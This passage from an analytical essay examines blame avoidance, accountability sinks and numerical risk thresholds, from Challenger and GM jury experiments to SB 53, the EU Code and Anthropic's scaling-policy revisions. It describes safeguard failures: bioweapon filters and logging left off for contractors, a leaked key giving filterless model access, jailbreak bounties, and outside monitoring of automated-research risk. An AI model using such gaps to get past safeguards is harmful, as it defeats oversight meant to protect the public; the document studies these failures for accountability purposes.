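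Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials avoid blame. People blame somebody when they believe that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person or organization was responsible for it. Officials can therefore argue about the harm, hand the decision to someone else, or follow a procedure that leaves them little discretion. A risk score helps with all three, because an executive can say that the score was within the limit, hire an outside evaluator to produce it, or adopt a rule that any model scoring below the limit goes on sale.

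Hood doesn't treat all blame avoidance as harmful. An executive who hands a biological weapons test to biologists may be avoiding blame, but the test will probably be better.

### Decisions that nobody can change

The rule that any model below the limit goes on sale could become what the economist Dan Davies calls an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In an accountability sink, a rule book or procedure determines the decision, so the people affected can't reach anyone with the power to change it. In one of the book's examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 live squirrels into a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right import papers. The staff were following an instruction from officials who didn't have to see the animals.

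Davies's principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. A committee that can reject a model with a good score, but doesn't, is still responsible, even if it uses the score as a shield. If the committee has no power to reject the model, the process is a sink. Questioning the members is then pointless, and anyone who wants an answer has to find the person who wrote the rule.

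Accountability sinks also keep information from the people who could act on it. If customers report that a model has helped somebody make poison, but their reports go to support staff who can't change the test or the limit, the company may keep using both.

Davies's cases show that accountability sinks exist, but not how common they are or whether numbers make them more likely. A company can create one without using any numbers. A rule may also be meant to remove discretion, since an official who can't bend it is harder to bribe. Porter found that outsiders often demand rules because they distrust the officials.

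### Answering for the method or the result

Organizations can hold people accountable for outcomes or for process. Under outcome accountability, an engineer has to answer for a bridge that falls down, however careful the calculations were. Process accountability instead requires the engineer to show that the calculations were sound, and the engineer may then be forgiven if the bridge falls.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found more advantages in process accountability than in outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarizes that research and later studies. People who expected to explain their methods were less likely to keep spending on a failing project. They also searched more thoroughly for information and gave more accurate probabilities.

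Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to most workplaces, so the results may support risk scores less than they seem to, even though a documented test is a process that others can inspect. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any question. Employees often know exactly what their managers will accept, so they can follow a poor procedure and use it as an excuse when things go wrong. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently, because people in the process groups usually expected an interview about their reasoning, while some in the outcome groups were only offered a bonus for correct answers.

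In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. It improves when people expect, before they decide, to face questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) also warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends careful trials of any new scheme.

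A release committee that only has to show a failure rate below 5% knows the acceptable answer before it meets. Even with the same score, the members have a reason to read the transcripts if a sceptical outsider is going to question them before the release and might ask about the 12 successful attacks or why the limit is 5%.

Outcome accountability can work better on uncertain questions, at least when the answers come quickly. In a ten-month forecasting experiment with 1,850 volunteers, the organizers judged one group only on accuracy and another on its diligence and the quality of its explanations. The first group's combined forecasts had about 15% less error. But those forecasters learned within months whether they had been right about events such as a North Korean missile test. AI executives can't learn from repeated catastrophes in the same way, so for the worst risks their overseers have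 to judge the process they use to make decisions.

### Two estimates for one space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident and asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end that way. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000.

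If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers could have checked their figure against past launches. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and counted 121 failures, or about 4%. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets and perhaps slightly under 1 in 100 with special care. Because each shuttle had two boosters, even 1 in 100 per booster would mean about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials objected that the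 shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Officials also turned a warning into a reassuring number. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Engineers use that term for spare strength beyond the load they expect, but the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared this to ordinary traffic cracking a beam in a new bridge a third of the way through, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

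The definition of failure changed too. Turbine blades in the main engines were cracking. US aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but people at NASA argued for counting only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle seems to have shielded their launch decisions, because it made launches look safe and had little basis in the flight records. Feynman didn't claim to know whom it was meant to persuade, and thought the managers might have been fooling themselves. The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of main engine failure, while those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000.

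But the numbers also helped expose the managers. If the engineers had said "some risk" and the managers "very low risk", an investigator might have attributed the difference to temperament. A thousandfold gap was much harder to dismiss. If a rule had required managers to reconcile such estimates before each launch, they would have had to explain the gap while they could still delay a flight.

### Juries that punish the calculation

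A manager who reads about Challenger might decide it is safer to write down the engineers' estimate than the reassuring one, but American car makers had reason to think it was safer to write down no estimate at all.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are added to the victims' compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Six people had suffered severe burns when a speeding drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. A GM engineer had analyzed such fires, valuing each life at $200,000, and calculated that preventing the deaths was worth about $2.20 per new car. The victims' lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi traces the size of the award partly to the company's analysis.

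Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, objects to GM's number but not to the practice of calculating one. Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from the money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $9.1 million for one expected death. At about $7 million per life, a typical estimate around the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car, and GM's own method would have favored moving the tank.

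To test whether a better analysis would protect a company, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of an invented case. In it, people died after a car maker decided not to change an electrical system, though the change would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 per car. In a follow-up, another 206 people received two more versions.

| What the company had done | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
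|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the compensation in the case | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

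The company that used the regulator's figure valued each life at $3 million, nearly four times the $800,000 another company used, but it got the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. By the regulator's method, ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the change would have cost.

Under these awards, a company pays less after an accident if it never analyzed the risk. Including the $800,000 in compensation, an accident costs the company $1.8 million if it did no analysis and $10.8 million if it did one using the regulator's figure. The analysis might lead the company to fix the fault and avoid the accident. But on these awards alone, even if the analysis and the repair were free, the analysis would have to prevent the accident at least 83% of the time for the company to break even.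 A lawyer who thinks only about damages would advise against the analysis, and the company might never discover a fault that it could have fixed cheaply.

Viscusi thinks this happened at GM. In 2014 the US government fined the company $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had by then caused thirteen documented deaths. GM's 315-page investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch. GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". When somebody asked who would act, staff would fold their arms and point at other people, which they called the "GM salute". This fits the theory, but Viscusi infers the cause from the sequence of events, and GM could have become careless for other reasons.

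The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts the experimental result but questions Viscusi's explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an accident was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun points out that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight can't easily explain why some versions led to larger awards. The jurors may have disagreed with economists about blame, since many people think it is morally worse to know about a danger and accept it than to overlook it.

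MacCoun adds that such experiments can reveal a bias but can't measure its size in real trials, where lawyers argue and jurors deliberate. So the $10 million figure isn't a forecast. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors. MacCoun doubts that the gap between judges and real juries is large.

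Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company followed the government's method and the safety measure failed the test, victims' lawyers couldn't use the analysis against the company. This would remove much of the penalty for calculating, but it would also give companies a reason to choose assumptions under which the measure fails. More broadly, Power wants the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. Neither proposal would excuse a company that found a worthwhile safety measure and ignored it.

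### What California and the EU require

An AI developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will kill many people, and then releases it, could face the same problem as GM. A jury might see the estimate as proof that the company knew about the risk. The newer laws on AI risk could offset this by requiring developers to produce a number anyway, but so far they don't.

The main duties in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, test models, choose safeguards and decide on releases. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. A company may rewrite its framework, as Anthropic has,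 but must publish its reasons for any material change.

The law defines a catastrophe partly by numbers, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe but sets no numerical threshold for the probability. Companies don't have to estimate that probability or state how high a probability they would accept.

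SB 53 is therefore mostly a form of process accountability. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that causes a disaster while following a weak framework may have complied with SB 53, although victims could still sue under other laws. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose reasonable, good-faith estimate proves wrong would not be fined under SB 53 for that estimate, but a jury could still find the company liable in a lawsuit over deaths the disaster caused.

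In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how to put the law into practice a year after it passed. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own methods and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The checking is less developed. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They also say the law's effect will depend partly on the choice of how detailed to make the frameworks. Two members of the group are close to the subject, as one now works for the state office that receives the incident reports and another for Anthropic. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

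The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring an argument. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from its most advanced models, meaning a large-scale harm such as a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. The estimate may be a probability range, an amount of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

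Signatories must set measurable tiers or other criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and justify the result in a report to the EU's AI Office. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead. The Code also requires them to assign responsibility for each risk to particular people, which should make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody was in charge.

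| | A number? | An argument? | A published policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Partly: summaries of assessments, and reasons for changing the policy | Yes |
| EU Code | No: an estimate, which can be in words | Yes, to the AI Office | Only a summary, and only where necessary to deal with the risk |

Under SB 53, the company with the 2.4% failure rate would have to show that it applied whatever limit its framework contains, and the public would see more of its policy than under the Code. The Code would also require the company to explain to the AI Office why a model that fails at that rate is safe enough to sell, so the regulator would see more of its reasoning. Under either, the company's lawyers could still advise it to describe the chance of a catastrophe as "low" without saying more.

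## What did thresholds and risk levels do inside AI companies?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its catastrophic risks as "low" or "very low", but it publishes more of its reasoning than its rivals, and outside reviewers have examined parts of it. Its record since 2023 is the best available evidence of how thresholds and risk levels affect a company that adopts them, although much of that record is Anthropic's own account.

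### If a model can do this, the company must do that

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog.

Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

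Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank until it knew more about such models. According to Anthropic (2026), the company hoped to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and hoped that rivals would copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

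Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The company originally allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote to the second version of the policy, it extended this exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

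### Tests that showed neither low risk nor high risk

The thresholds had their clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. In one test of the model, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the average scores as 25% without Claude and 63% with it, about 2.5 times as high and below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times.

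The margin of error on the 63% was plus or minus 13 percentage points. Even if the 25% was exact, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, which is a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it was no longer comfortable ruling that out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It left a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at ASL-2. People who used that model scored 1.7 times as high as people without it.

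The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen and block answers that could help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of forbidden questions, and more than 100 hackers a month have taken part. As of February 2026, the company knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones it learned about privately.

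Anthropic says it developed these filters to comply with its policy. That is plausible, but the evidence is the company's own statement, and it might have built some of the same filters without a policy, if only to avoid a scandal.

Later models made the danger harder to judge. On a multiple-choice virology test, Opus 4.6 scored 48% and human experts 22%. Claude models now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so Anthropic can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. An attacker would have to carry out a complex project over months, and experts disagree about how much of that work depends on practical skill that written advice can't replace. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available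 before the trials end.

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company could respond by assuming the worst and switching on the filters, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking governments or competitors to do something expensive.

### What replaced the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy. Anthropic cited the ambiguity of the thresholds and the slow pace of government action as reasons for the change. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

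Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. This kind of incentive matters for any threshold. The German banks had a similar incentive, since a lower estimate of a borrower's risk let them hold less capital.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
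|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place | It pauses, unless rivals lack equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 for models that reach the threshold | At least ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for more capable models | Higher ASLs, largely undefined | Published goals that are not binding |
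| Public account of the danger | Test results for each new model | Also a risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was more effective and cost about the same.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. But they expect that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have hurt the company, so it would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. If the company instead published a report admitting that the risk is too high and explaining why it was going ahead, that would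 cause much less alarm than a pause.

The rewrite made the written verdict more important and the threshold less important. A risk report is a company's periodic published argument about how much risk its models pose. In its first risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

### Sixteen colleagues and a missing answer

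The "very low" verdict was for automated research. The fear is that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers and speed up progress so much that power shifts abruptly between countries or companies, or away from people altogether. Williams and Freund report that until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company.

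Anthropic's tests had become less useful for checking whether a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, which imitates Anthropic's own research, it scored 0.613. The designer of that set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, so the tests could no longer rule it out.

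Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, had more than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey was weak evidence. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not "very low", the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

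The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and its introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But contacting only the people who gave alarming answers can bias a survey even when everyone is honest, because it corrects misreadings that made answers too high and misses those that made answers too low.

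One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR treated this as a significant error in its original review, published in May 2026. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR's broader objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that AI could make research much faster without fully replacing any researcher. Progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction.

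METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not yet exist when Anthropic published its verdict, so the company may have reached the right conclusion without adequately supporting it.

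### Eleven months without filters

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", a rating that depended heavily on the ASL-3 filters. In August 2026, the company disclosed that the filters had not been running for one large group of users from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026.

These users were contractors whose conversations with Claude models provide feedback for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both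 the filters and the logging, so the company's reviewers never saw the exchanges.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers attacked the models. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but if the model missed a dangerous conversation, staff probably never read it.

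In April 2026 Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The February report describes how Anthropic counted jailbreaks, tracked how many hackers were looking for them, and sent identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's to check that the filters blocked the same things on each. These checks could show how well the filters worked where they were running, but they didn't cover the contractors' platforms because nobody had thought of those as a source of risk.

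Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". Neither level has a probability attached, so an outsider can't tell whether the company's estimate rose by a tenth or a hundredfold. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that it has missed other problems of this kind. This second statement may matter more than the change of level, because it applies to every risk rating that depends on safeguards working as intended.

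### New wording for two thresholds

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons. By August, The Next Web reports, the company thought its models might help significantly but did not meet the new threshold. Because the old threshold required only significant help, the models might have met it.

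There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because even a good textbook helps a weapons team significantly, and replacing a scarce expert is closer to what would make an attack possible. But Anthropic adopted it when its models might already have met the earlier description. Similarly, people at NASA had a reason for counting only broken turbine blades as failures, but they did so after the blades had begun to crack.

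For automated research, Anthropic changed the threshold twice in six months.

| Policy in force | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|
| Until February 2026 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration of progress. |
| From February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. |
| From July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, or Anthropic expects it to be, and AI is a plausible cause. |

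In February, Anthropic removed its threshold about entry-level researchers. The same month, it reported that crossing this threshold was getting harder to rule out. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company no longer promises to make that case, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

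The July change is harder to classify as stricter or looser. Twice the fastest pace is a higher threshold than twice the average pace over the same years. But Anthropic now also has to count progress it expects but hasn't yet seen, and AI need only be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

In the August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In early November, it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

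METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

The other document was a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the central estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

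A range from 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether the true figure is above 2, so the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described in biology also exists for a numerical threshold. But the number made the disagreement easier to see, because Cotra could compare METR's estimate with a threshold that Anthropic had published.

The figure of two refers to overall progress, and researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to reach it. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of their speed, so they would have to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks they would need to work nearer ten times as fast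 today, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

The median estimate in the February survey was that AI had doubled staff productivity. On Cotra's assumptions, and ignoring the shortage of easy ideas, a doubling would speed up overall progress by roughly 20% to 40%. By the autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold increase. METR doubts that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work, but the twelvefold figure is at least close to what Cotra's model requires.

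Anthropic also estimated the pace of progress directly in its February report, concluding with low confidence that it had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so. By METR's later measurement, as Cotra describes it, the faster pace began around October 2025, four months before the report. Perhaps nobody could have detected the change so soon, but a threshold based on the speed of progress may give little warning if the evidence takes most of a year to become clear.

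### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first policy. SaferAI gave OpenAI and Anthropic nearly equal grades, which is consistent with that account. None of the three companies had stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity.

Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research used to give a doubling of the rate of progress as an example, but now uses the vaguer term "substantial" acceleration. Anthropic's threshold used to compare AI with an entry-level researcher, and is now a doubling. If METR found that Google DeepMind's rate of progress had doubled, the company could dispute whether that was "substantial". Anthropic could dispute the measurement, but not whether a doubling meets its threshold.

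Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its risk reports. They found no other leading developer that explained in a structured way why it went ahead with a model. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable to the filter disclosure. Anthropic's mistakes are therefore much better documented than its competitors', but that isn't evidence that it makes more of them.

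### Did the thresholds discipline the company?

On the favourable reading, the thresholds made Anthropic do things it might otherwise have postponed. It built filters before it was sure it needed them, and some other companies have built similar ones. It published enough about its staff survey for METR to find the survey's faults. It corrected its verdict when it found that the filters had been off. It also rewrote its policy openly before the higher levels came into force, instead of keeping the promise to pause and then using the exception in the footnote.

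The unfavourable reading is that Anthropic loosened its thresholds whenever a model came near one that would have been expensive to cross. It dropped the promise to pause, replaced the entry-level researcher threshold when its tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached it, and reworded the weapons threshold when its models might have met it.

In two cases at Anthropic, the test score did not determine the outcome. Opus 4 scored below the threshold in the biological weapons trial (2.5 against 2.8), but Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Opus 4.6 scored above the threshold in the research tests (0.613 against 0.6), but Anthropic called the risk very low on other grounds.

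The burden of complying may explain the difference. Anthropic describes the ASL-3 safeguards as affordable, while the higher thresholds could have led to a pause. The difference may also have innocent explanations, since the 0.6 was one test designer's judgement and METR agreed with the verdict on Opus 4.6. But the overall record suggests that the thresholds worked while Anthropic could manage the burden of complying on its own, and that it changed them when it thought it couldn't. The biological filters are a worthwhile result, but much less than the original policy seemed to promise.

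### Who could veto, revise or publish a judgement

Anthropic made all of these judgements itself, and outsiders could examine some of them on terms that the company had agreed to.

| Anthropic's verdict | Outside review | Anthropic's power over the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February: "very low" | METR | Could redact it or veto publication | No redactions. METR accepted the verdict but not the evidence. |
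| Known weapons, February: "very low but not negligible" | METR did not review it | None needed | Anthropic changed it to "low" in August. |
| Automated research, August: low | METR | Could redact non-public information | METR agreed, but thought the company might have crossed its early-warning threshold. |

Anthropic also had a right of veto over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and did not redact anything. A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their wording. METR's reviews are blunt and show no sign of this. METR has said that it wants to end the general veto and allow companies only to make redactions.

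Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already pose. Under the February policy, an outside review was compulsory only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic also considered the report "significantly redacted". The company therefore helped decide whether outsiders would check its work. By August the Trust could ask for an outside review, but it had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz recommends that the Trust ask for one next time.

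None of these arrangements gave METR the power to change a verdict or delay a release. Its influence came from publishing, and Anthropic controlled part of what it could publish. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

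That is a sensible reason for secrecy, since publishing the details might speed up the race that the threshold is about. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers trying to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold can't choose between those interpretations without seeing the evidence.

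## Do scores push loss of control out of view?

Anthropic and METR can argue about whether AI has doubled the pace of research because people can try to measure that pace. Nobody has a comparable scale for how close people are to losing control of AI systems. If organizations focus mostly on what they can measure, loss of control may get less attention than it deserves.

More precisely, the hypothesis is that an organization facing two equally serious dangers will give more staff, tests and meeting time to the one it can measure. A company's neglect of loss of control wouldn't confirm this, because its managers may think the danger is remote, or a law may have required them to work on something else first.

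The management scholar William Ocasio gave a reason to expect such an effect in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He argued that managers can think about only a few issues at a time. Their actions depend on which issues they notice, and that depends on the firm's meetings, procedures and reporting lines. The imaginary release committee discussed chemical weapons because a test had put them on its agenda. If a danger has no test, a member who worries about it has to raise it unprompted, after twenty other items, so the committee can overlook it without anyone deciding to ignore it.

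Ocasio's theory also allows an unmeasured danger to stay in view. A firm could keep it on the agenda by requiring one executive to report on it every month.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor, makes a related argument about government in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Risk regulation makes organizations assess and reduce dangers in advance, and usually does little to compensate people afterwards. Kaminski argues that it works best on problems people can quantify and works poorly on the rest. It also tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, rather than on whether they should use it at all.

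Harms can be hard to count for different reasons. Software that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may humiliate that person. This happens often enough to study, but humiliation has no natural unit. A loss of control over AI might have an obvious unit, such as deaths, but there are no past catastrophes to count.

### 844 questions out of 194,955

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what AI tests leave out. The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm, and the researchers counted how many questions in public benchmarks tested each one. They used five benchmarks that leading developers often report, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, that the developers' documents didn't mention.

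The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, so the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify them. Human experts had labelled a sample of 597 for comparison. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities are relevant to each of the Code's four main risks. Some questions count towards more than one risk.

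| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the most specific capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
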